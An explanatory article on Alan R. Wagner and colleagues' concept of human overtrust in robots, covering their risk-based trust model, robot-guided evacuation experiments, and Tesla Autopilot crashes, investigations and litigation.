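# Alan R. Wagner on overtrust in robots and automated systems

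## What Wagner and his co-authors mean by overtrust

Overtrust is a term from research on how people use robots and other automated systems. A person overtrusts a machine when they rely on it after misjudging the risk, by underestimating how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, or both. For example, a driver who naps because the car seems to steer well may be overtrusting it.

Alan R. Wagner, a roboticist at Pennsylvania State University, has studied trust between people and robots since his 2009 doctoral thesis. He wrote "Overtrust in the Robotic Age", a 2018 essay for a general computing readership, with the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ayanna Howard. They argue that people tend to rely on robots more than is warranted, and that designers should plan for this.

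Wagner earned his first degree in psychology and then a doctorate in computer science, according to Penn State's Rock Ethics Institute, where he is a senior research associate. His main post is in Penn State's Department of Aerospace Engineering, whose *Faculty & Staff Directory* lists him as an associate professor. Borenstein directs graduate research ethics programs at Georgia Tech and works on robot ethics, engineering ethics and bioethics. Howard was a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Georgia Tech when the essay came out. She later became dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and Spelman College (2026), a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, appointed her president from August 1, 2026.

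The essay fills three pages of the September 2018 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, in the Computing Ethics column. It is an opinion piece with eleven references and no new data, so its evidence comes from the studies it cites. Borenstein's CV, hosted by Georgia Tech, lists it as a non-refereed article. The essay defines overtrust, then discusses emergencies, drawing on an experiment in which people followed a robot during a simulated fire, and then self-driving cars. It gives one sentence to healthcare robots for children and ends with recommendations, mostly for designers.

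Their definition has two parts because risk depends on both how likely the machine is to fail and how much the person loses if it does. Under the essay's definition, a parent overtrusts a child's walking device if they know it sometimes stumbles but haven't thought about what would happen if it stumbled at the top of a staircase. So does a parent who fears the staircase but wrongly believes that the device never stumbles.

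Wagner and his co-authors chose the word "trust" deliberately. They write that people behave toward robots much as they do toward other people, with similar attitudes. People may credit a robot with knowledge it lacks, or assume its movements are what its builder intended when it is malfunctioning. A word like "reliance" would describe the behavior but leave out these beliefs.

The essay also links trust in "intelligent" machines to automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. The authors call such trust, in a sense, a more extreme version of that bias, and note that early research dealt mainly with autopilots and factory automation. They cite a 1997 article in *Human Factors* by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped).

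Overtrust is only loosely comparable to automation bias. Automation bias requires a conflict between the machine and other evidence, such as a gauge or what a person sees, but overtrust doesn't. A passenger in a smoothly running car can be badly wrong about how often such cars crash, even when nothing contradicts the car. And a pilot who sides with the autopilot against a gauge may have judged the risks correctly, for all an onlooker can tell.

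### The outcome matrix and the risk formula

The essay builds on a more formal account of trust in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), which defines trust as a belief. The trustor accepts a risk, believing that the trustee will act to reduce it. Earlier researchers had described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as an attitude. Wagner and his colleagues replaced vulnerability with risk because a programmer can compute risk, and they wanted a robot to be able to work out when someone was trusting it.

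Their computation uses the outcome matrix from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The matrix is a table of what a player receives under each combination of choices. They dropped two of game theory's usual assumptions, that players know the game in advance and that players act out of rational self-interest.

In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette use stories about two characters, Bob and Alice. In one, Bob must decide whether to perform a task with Alice. The amounts are what Bob receives.

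| | Bob relies on Alice | Bob does not rely on Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice performs well | $2,000 | $400 |
| Alice performs badly | $0 | $400 |

In the left-hand column, Bob relies on Alice and gets either $2,000 or nothing, depending on how she performs. The $2,000 difference is what he has at stake. Wagner and colleagues require this difference to exceed some minimum, since very small risks hardly affect people's decisions.

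In the right-hand column, Bob declines to trust Alice and gets $400 whatever she does. The model requires this option because a person who cannot decline has not decided to trust. The person deciding must also receive the most if they trust and the other party honors that trust, less if they don't trust, and the least if they trust and the other party breaks that trust. Bob would receive $2,000, $400 and $0 respectively, so the matrix meets both conditions.

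Finally, Bob has to choose without knowing what Alice will do, and he has to think it likely enough that she will perform well. Wagner and colleagues write the second condition as *p* > *k*, where *p* is the probability Bob gives to a good performance and *k* is a threshold they don't specify. With the figures in the table, if Bob cared only about his average winnings, he would set *k* at 20%, since a 20% chance of $2,000 is worth the same on average as a certain $400. If he were more cautious, he would set it higher.

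If the payoffs were different, the situation might not involve trust. If every cell held $2,000, Bob would risk nothing. If he received $2,000 for one choice and $0 for the other regardless of what Alice did, he would be relying only on himself. If Alice's performance alone determined his payment, he would depend on her completely but have no decision to make.

Wagner and Robinette tested whether ordinary readers' judgments of trust matched the model's. They recruited 128 people online, gave each of them twelve short stories built on such matrices, and asked whether the character's decision showed trust. When a matrix met the model's conditions for trust, 93% of answers agreed with the model, compared with 66% when it did not. Agreement was lowest, at 36%, for stories in which Bob's payment depended only on Alice's performance and he gained if she did well. Under the model, these stories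 involve no trust, but many participants explained that "Bob trusts Alice's performance." So in ordinary speech, people will call it trust when someone merely depends on another, even without a choice. This is a reason for caution when experimenters ask participants if they "trusted" a robot, because participants may be using a broader definition of trust than the model's.

The risk itself is a sum. For each way things could go wrong, multiply the loss by its probability, then add up the results:

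*R* = Σ *L* × *p*

Here *L* is the loss and *p* is now the probability of the bad outcome. Bob faces only one bad outcome, so his sum has a single term. His loss is the difference between the good result and the bad one, $2,000. If he thinks Alice has a 10% chance of performing badly, his risk is $200. Wagner and colleagues then compare that figure with θ (theta), the person's aversion to this type of risk at that moment. The same person may happily gamble with money but hate the thought of a broken leg.

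All of these are the trustor's own estimates. Wagner and colleagues say that the decision depends on perceived risk rather than actual risk. They use the example of the trust fall, a party game in which one player leans backward and another catches. A weak or distracted catcher raises the chance of a fall. Rusty nails on the ground raise the loss from a fall, however good the catcher is. A player who hasn't looked down will lean back as readily over nails as over grass. The essay defines overtrust as underestimating the loss *L*, its probability *p*, or both.

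### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A person is deciding whether to hand a task to a machine. Doing so saves effort worth 1 unit, whether or not the machine fails. The person estimates that the chance of failure is 1% and that a failure would lose 10 units. The actual chance is 10%, and the actual loss is 100 units.

| | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
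|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person believes | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Right about the chance only | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Right about the loss only | 1% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| The truth | 10% | 100 | 10 | −9 |

The person believes that using the machine brings a gain of 1 unit and an expected loss of 0.1 units, so using it seems worthwhile. That conclusion follows from the person's inputs, but the inputs are wrong. The true expected loss is 10 units, so each use leaves the person 9 units worse off on average.

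The middle rows show how the two errors combine. Each estimate is too low by a factor of ten, so together they make the risk look a hundred times smaller than it is. Either error alone would have brought the person to the break-even point, where a little caution would tip the decision the right way. Errors can also cancel. For example, someone who put the chance of failure at 1% and the loss at 1,000 units would get the correct expected loss of 10, and decline. That person has underestimated the machine's failure rate but not the overall risk, so the essay's definition, read strictly, does not count this as overtrust.

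### Calibrated trust and undertrust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Few machines are equally reliable everywhere. Suppose the machine in the example fails one time in a thousand in dry weather and one time in ten in rain. A user who has learned over a dry summer how often it fails has calibrated trust in August. If the user's beliefs about the machine stay the same, that user overtrusts it in the first storm of autumn. Wagner and Howard have treated calibration as an engineering problem. Wagner's research profile at Penn State lists an Air Force grant of about $763,000, shared between them, for systems that "actively calibrate a user's trust".

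Undertrust, the opposite error, means rejecting a machine that would have served the person better than the alternative. If the beliefs and facts in the example are swapped, the person fears a 10% chance of losing 100 units when the real risk is a 1% chance of losing 10. The person then turns the machine down and gives up an average gain of 0.9 units each time. Wagner and colleagues mention undertrust mainly in connection with people whose bad experiences have left them unwilling to trust anyone. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard do not discuss it in the essay, which is a real omission because whether a warning or a plainer design helps depends on which way the user's beliefs were wrong. Another warning will do harm if the user already fears the machine too much.

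### What counts as overtrust and what does not

Because the definition concerns beliefs, following a bad robot does not by itself show overtrust. Wagner and colleagues ran online experiments in which participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting through a simulated maze quickly, and could choose whether to use a robot guide. After a robot guided them badly, participants tended to report trusting it less, but many still chose it for a second maze. Their comments suggested that they considered a poor guide better than none. They may have been wrong about that, but they had noticed that the robot was a poor guide.

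Others may follow a robot because they see no alternative. In the fire experiment, many participants never noticed the emergency exit sign, and Wagner and colleagues accept that these people may not have been trusting the robot at all, because they did not realize they had a choice. A thrill-seeker who knows the odds and takes the ride anyway is reckless rather than overtrusting, because that person's θ is unusual but the estimates of *L* and *p* are accurate.

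A person can also overtrust a machine that works, and this is easier to miss. In the invented example, the machine does its job nine times out of ten. The user misjudges the risk just as badly on those nine occasions as on the tenth, but nothing happens to reveal the mistake. A run of good results is likely to lower the user's estimate of the chance of failure even further. A safe arrival is therefore weak evidence that the passenger's trust was calibrated, especially where failures are rare and severe.

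To show overtrust in the strict sense, a researcher needs to know what the person believed about the chance of failure and the size of the loss, as well as the true values. The beliefs are hard to measure because people asked afterward may infer them from what they did. The true loss in a staged emergency is close to zero, since ethics boards do not let experimenters put volunteers in real danger. A participant who suspects this and follows the robot anyway has judged the risk correctly.

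## Experiments on whether people follow robots that have failed

Most of the essay's evidence about emergencies comes from one experiment at Georgia Tech, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Wagner and Howard ran it with two graduate assistants and the roboticist Paul Robinette, who made it part of his doctoral dissertation.

### The 2016 fire experiment

Georgia Tech Research Institute's press release *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the true purpose of the research. Each volunteer followed a brightly colored robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. In some cases it first led the volunteer into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

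In the conference room, the volunteers closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They could go where the robot pointed or leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

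All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes earlier. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette said. The result also went against the model of trust that the researchers were developing. Under that model, people who have just seen a robot lose its way should think another failure more likely, and so decide that following it is too risky.

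The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies of different failures. For several people, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another condition the robot made its error during the emergency itself, by pointing to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Most people in that condition did not leave safely by the way they had come in, and some went toward the dark room. Still, errors during the emergency were the only thing the team found that persuaded anyone not to follow, according to a passage of the paper in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

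The essay's figure of 95% covers all 42 people. Wagner and colleagues report that all 13 people whose robot had not failed followed it, and that 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed followed it or stood beside it. Subtracting the main study's numbers from these totals gives the follow-up results.

| | People | Followed or stood by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, good guidance earlier | 13 | 13 |
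| Main study, bad guidance earlier | 13 | 13 |
| Follow-up studies | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 40 (95%) |

The 95% includes people who stood next to the robot in the smoky hallway as well as those who went where it pointed. Those who stood there may have been confused or waiting for a member of staff. The main study was the only one in which everyone followed the robot.

### Virtual evacuations in which errors did reduce following

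The team was surprised partly because its earlier experiments, on computer screens, had produced the opposite result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of a simulated building using the arrow keys. Participants did this twice, in different buildings, and chose before each round whether to use a robot guide. A good robot went straight to the exit, while a bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit.

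In the emergency version, 129 participants had 60 seconds per round to get out and "survive". About half of the 60 who followed a bad robot in the first round turned it down in the second, compared with only one of the 30 who had followed a good robot. How the bad robot had failed made little difference.

In the other version, the maze game for a $1 bonus, use of the robot fell by 30% after bad guidance and by 17% after good guidance. At the start, 85% of people playing for money accepted the robot, compared with 70% in the emergency version, where many participants wrote that they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The scenario may not fully explain these differences, because only the emergency robot had arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot.

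A later online version more closely resembled the fire experiment. The robot met participants at the entrance to an office building and got lost on the way to a meeting room, and then an unexpected emergency began. Wagner and colleagues report that the share of participants who followed the robot again fell sharply. In the 2016 experiment, they tried to recreate this scenario with a real robot.

In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) then tested how a crowd affects whether people follow a robot. They recruited 480 people online and gave them 40 seconds to leave a simulated office. In half of the conditions, animated people ran to the left while the robot directed the participant to the right. Both exits were out of view and equally far away. The researchers also compared a single robot that led the way with a chain of stationary robots, each pointing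 to the next. The table shows the percentage of people who followed the robots.

| | One robot leads the way | Stationary robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier error | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier error | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd, no earlier error | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd, earlier error | 12% | 3% |

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports that 12% of people followed the leading robot against the crowd after seeing the "earlier error", a pointless figure-eight on the way to a meeting room. About 78% went with the crowd. This group was the baseline for a study of robots that explain themselves.

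The earlier error reduced the rate of following the leading robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by 33 when there was one. People may therefore pay more attention to a robot's record when they have another source of guidance. A crowd running toward an exit is also evidence that the exit is open, since the people in it may know.

### Why the results differed

The fire experiment and the online studies differed in several ways at once, so their different results cannot be attributed entirely to any one factor. One difference was how much participants knew about their options. In the 2017 emergency version, people read beforehand that those with a bad guide typically did not survive and that about half of those without a robot did. They were then asked on screen whether they wanted the robot. Volunteers in the fire experiment had no such figures, and nobody pointed out that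 they had a choice.

The experiments also differed in what the robot had failed at. In the 2017 mazes, it failed to find an exit quickly and then offered to do the same job again. In the fire experiment, it had failed to find a conference room, which is weaker evidence about whether it can find the way out in a fire. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the online office robot also got lost on the way to a meeting room, and participants held that against it.

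Wagner's own explanation is that emergencies change how people think. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he describes evacuees as tense, confused and "pliable", and as reacting to a robot without considering how well it performs. He concludes that researchers should not rely on simulated evacuations without supporting real-world experiments. An online participant watching a countdown on a screen may want to win, but there is no smoke or alarm in the building.

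Later physical tests have again found very high rates of following. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), which Wagner co-wrote, researchers set off a smoke alarm during what seemed to be an ordinary robot experiment with 112 people. Overall, 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit; the similarity to the essay's 95% is a coincidence. The study compared individuals with groups, and one approach to robot design with another. It didn't compare robots that performed well with robots that performed badly, so it adds little about whether people follow robots that have failed.

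*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, tested whether people behave the same way in a virtual evacuation as in a real building. It repeated an earlier physical experiment in a matching virtual environment. In both, a robot led people to a room where they read an article until a fire alarm sounded, and then tried to lead them past nearby, familiar exits to a distant one. The exits people chose, the time they took and their trust in the robot corresponded closely between the two experiments.

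This makes it unlikely that people are warier of robots simply because a scene is virtual. The keyboard mazes, with their countdowns and printed odds, may have been too unlike an evacuation. But the comparison was between two environments, so it doesn't show whether a robot's earlier error would matter as little in virtual reality as it did in the experiment with smoke.

### The UC Merced study

In a virtual-reality study reported in the press in December 2026, nearly three in five participants followed a failed robot into simulated mortal danger, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, led the study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Its design resembles a virtual-reality testbed from *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman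 and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that Wagner co-wrote.

A Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), gives more detail. About 300 students entered a virtual copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk, and faced either a fire or a shooting. The researchers added the smell of smoke and warm air from a heater for the fire, and played recordings of screams and breaking glass for the shooting. The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistakes, then announced an emergency and told the student to follow it.

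Fifty-nine percent of participants walked past a safe exit or hiding place toward the flames or the gunfire. Participants followed a humanoid robot more often (69%) than a non-humanoid one (49%). Students who liked robots more were more likely to follow. When the robot shut down, every participant immediately fled to safety or hid.

The researchers' explanation is that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens an instinct to seek help from others, which becomes dangerous when the helper is a machine that makes mistakes. The shutdown result suggests that participants took the emergency seriously. But they knew the fire could not burn them, so the 59% can't be used to predict how many people would walk into a real fire.

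A UC Merced profile of the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook describes another study from his lab, in which more than half of the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay.

### A simulated drone strike and a dormitory door

Two other studies look at deference to robots outside evacuations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, including Wagner, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72%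 before its advice and fell to 54% when it disagreed. Since their first answers were usually right, the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them. It had warned them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were correct, so the experiment shows overtrust from the outset rather than trust that survives an error.

Booth and colleagues (2017) ran the dormitory study outside the laboratory, with people who did not know they were in an experiment. As Wagner and colleagues describe it, a robot stood at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked passersby to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. When the robot looked as if it was delivering food, individuals did so about 80% of the time. Fifteen people recognized that the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. The essay cites this as overtrust, but those 13 had considered the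 possibility of a bomb. They may have thought it very unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse. Wagner and colleagues concede that people may defer to a robot they don't trust.

### Rival explanations

In the fire experiment, most participants said afterward that they had followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because it would not or could not be programmed to lead people astray. These beliefs about the chance of failure were wrong in this case, so they fit the definition of overtrust. Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake.

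Other answers fit the definition less well. When the researchers asked about trust, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had done. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but rightly did not feel in immediate danger.

Alternatively, people may have followed the robot out of deference to authority. The Georgia Tech team suggested that it might have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) took up the idea in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asking whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit. The sign on the robot's side is the most obvious possible source of authority, but the emergency robot in the 2017 mazes also had a sign, and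 about half of the people it misled stopped using it after one failure. If a sign does create authority, it seems to do so only in a more convincing emergency.

People may instead have been deferring to the experimenters. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told the volunteers to follow it. The 2016 paper suggested that the volunteers may have been polite, or may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Online participants had no researcher nearby and were quicker to abandon a bad robot, as this explanation predicts. It does not explain the dormitory results, because nobody there knew there was an experiment. Nor does it easily explain the 20-point gap between the two robot shapes at Merced, because a student who wanted to please the researchers had the same reason to follow either robot.

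Alternatively, following the robot may have been a reasonable guess. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in through, so a back exit was a sensible choice, and an emergency robot might well know where the fire is. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that leading people to a conference room was plainly not the robot's main purpose, so its mistakes on the way there revealed little about how it would do in a fire. The dark room is harder to explain this way, since anyone could see that furniture blocked it, but very few people faced that choice. The Merced study is stronger evidence against this explanation, because its robot led people past safety and toward the danger.

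Some people, such as the volunteers in the fire experiment who never noticed the exit sign, may not have chosen between the robot and the exit. At Merced, everyone found safety as soon as the robot shut down, so the way out cannot have been hard to find. But a robot that moves and talks may hold people's attention until it stops, so its followers may never have considered the exit.

The effect of shape is the best evidence that people were responding to something other than reliability, since both robots at Merced had made the same kind of mistakes. It does not show whether the students thought the humanoid was more competent or just found it harder to refuse. In the drone-strike study, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people thought the robot was competent, rather than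 merely obeying it. However, they collected the ratings after the task, and people who had just deferred to a robot may have rated it as intelligent to justify doing so.

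## Self-driving cars and healthcare robots for children

Road crashes are a harder test of the idea that people overtrust machines than the evacuation experiments were. Drivers are in real danger, which the participants in those experiments were not, and cars record much of what their drivers do.

### Partial automation and driverless cars

Most of Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's argument about "self-driving cars" concerns partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known example, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering body, classes such systems as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5.

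People riding in a driverless car don't need to supervise it, though they may misjudge how likely it is to crash. One example is Tesla's Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States.

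### The argument about drivers

The essay considers how drivers behave when an automated system usually works. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive while Autopilot is on, but people with little to do find it hard to keep watching. They may eat, drink or watch a movie, and the authors mention videos of people sitting in the back seat at highway speed. Drivers may also underestimate the chance of a crash or misread the car's warnings. If the system then fails, perhaps without warning, nobody is ready to take over.

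The authors base their claim that drivers underestimate the danger on the fire experiment. They reason that if people defer to a robot that has just failed, drivers may do the same. The analogy is loose because the volunteers had spent only minutes with the robot, while a driver may have had the car for years.

A hypothetical example shows why inattention matters so much. Suppose a partially automated car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. An attentive driver fails to correct 1 of every 100 such mistakes, and an inattentive driver fails to correct 20.

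| | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 500,000 |
| Partial automation, attentive driver | 1,000,000 |
| Partial automation, inattentive driver | 50,000 |

The system halves the crash rate when the driver is attentive, but the rate is ten times that of an ordinary car when the driver is not. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year sees the system make only about one dangerous mistake a year, so they have little to learn from and little reason to stay alert.

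There is some evidence that better automation makes drivers less attentive, though the effect may be small. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) cites a General Motors study in which most of drivers' glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. Long glances may have been slightly more frequent when the car's lane keeping was perfect than when it was imperfect.

### The 2016 crash

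The fatal crash in the essay happened near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing the car's driver. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

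The system failed as abruptly as the essay suggests. It never registered the truck, so it neither braked nor sounded a collision warning. Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic, and no other carmaker NHTSA contacted had automatic braking that could. The driver did not brake or steer, though he had time to act. The NTSB calculated that he could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds, and NHTSA put the figure at seven seconds or more.

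Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but never escalated to a second chime. He seems to have touched the wheel when prompted and then let go. If he thought the warnings were about his hands rather than his attention, he misread them much as the authors feared.

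The NTSB concluded that the driver's pattern of use showed overreliance on the automation and a poor understanding of its limits. He had used Autopilot on roads that Tesla's manual ruled out. But the board could not determine whether he was unaware of the manual's guidance or ignored it, or why he was inattentive. If he did not know the system's limits, he probably misjudged the risk, which is overtrust. He may instead have been reckless if he knew the limits and carried on, and his eight speeding violations in about five years are consistent with that. He may also have been distracted. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, but the crash had damaged his phone and one laptop too badly for them to be sure.

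The NTSB also blamed the truck driver, who failed to yield, and Autopilot's design, which let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods. It reached similar conclusions about a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla drove under a truck.

NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its investigators calculated that the rate of crashes per mile in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure covers all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before the installation. It is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars were while steering themselves.

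### The recall

Seven years later, NHTSA took a much harsher view. Its investigators examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. The last column is an interpretation, since the investigators did not classify crashes by what drivers believed.

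| What happened | Crashes | What the driver may have got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | Was not watching, through overtrust or ordinary distraction |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | Thought the car was still steering |
| The car left a wet or slippery road | 145 | Thought Autopilot could cope, or did not notice the conditions |

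The crashes on slippery roads may be the closest to overtrust, because a driver who has learned to rely on Autopilot in dry weather can easily expect too much of it in the rain. Drivers who accidentally switched off Autosteer were also wrong about the car, but about whether the system was on rather than how well it worked. The largest group is the hardest to interpret, because drivers who look at their phones are overtrusting the car only if they do so because it seems to be driving well. Those who would have looked anyway are just distracted, and their crashes may look the same.

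NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The investigators argued that Autopilot's controls encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on the driver were weak. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

In December 2023, after NHTSA had presented its findings, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars covered by the investigation to improve their warnings and reduce confusion about when Autopilot was on. About 99% had received the fix by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new one into whether the fix worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

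### The Florida verdict and later crashes

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of an Autopilot-equipped Model S had gone through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the damages against Tesla came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

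Drivers also reach for their phones in cars without Autopilot, so reaching for one is evidence of overtrust only if the driver did it because he expected Autopilot to handle the road ahead. The separate question for the jury was how to divide legal responsibility, and a company can share the blame for a distracted driver's crash if its product made distraction more dangerous.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. A business lobby has filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard features. The case page, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's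 $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, also needs a supervising driver in the cars Tesla sells to the public. In March 2026, NHTSA advanced its investigation of the system to a stage that typically comes before a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns poor visibility and the effectiveness of warnings, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

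Crashes continue, but counting them does not measure overtrust. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings that list one of the two systems as engaged, though much of the public record is redacted. Such a label can be misleading. In Texas, a Tesla drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system.

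### Driverless cars and "robophobia"

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard accept that self-driving cars may crash less often than human drivers, but they ask what the remaining crashes will be like. A car with a failed sensor might keep driving into things until it was too damaged to move. They imagine an automated truck doing this in a shopping mall.

A less dramatic case suggests that they were right to expect different kinds of failure. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining 2,895 cars run by the driverless-taxi company Waymo over school bus violations. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo issued a software fix, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. Human drivers also break the rules around school buses, but they do it individually, while one software fault can affect thousands of cars.

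The authors also imagine parents sending their children alone to a grandparent's house. Writing in 2018, they grant that this might be reasonable if crashes were extremely rare, but doubt that anyone could safely assume so. The example only makes sense for a driverless car, because a child can't supervise a partially automated one. The risk therefore depends on how often such cars crash and what happens to a child who is alone in a crash, not on whether a passenger's attention drifts.

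The evidence on crash rates now favors driverless cars. In comparisons Waymo has published, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. However, Waymo's own researchers made many of these comparisons, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The results apply only to the cities and conditions in which Waymo's taxis run, and not to other companies' cars. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are rare, with roughly one for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. But a parent who trusts a Waymo more than a teenage driver may well have judged the risk correctly.

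In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people and the law are too hostile to machines. He thinks a machine should be judged by whether it does better than whatever it would replace, and shouldn't be rejected for its flaws alone. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year with little public notice, while a single death involving a self-driving car makes international headlines. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, Arizona's governor shut the program down, but the more than a thousand deaths in crashes with human drivers in the state in 2018 drew no comparable response. Woods also cites survey evidence that more than 75% of American drivers would be scared to travel in a self-driving car, and studies in which patients prefer a human provider even when told the machine is more effective.

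His point about comparison exposes a gap in the essay, which says little about the risks of relying on humans instead. His crash figures are less convincing. He compares Tesla's claim of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its technology engaged to a national average of one per 492,000 miles. But human drivers were supervising those Teslas, so the figure measures the car and driver together. Drivers also use such systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Even the Uber case involved human as well as machine failure, since, as Woods notes, a human test driver was at the wheel and failed to intervene.

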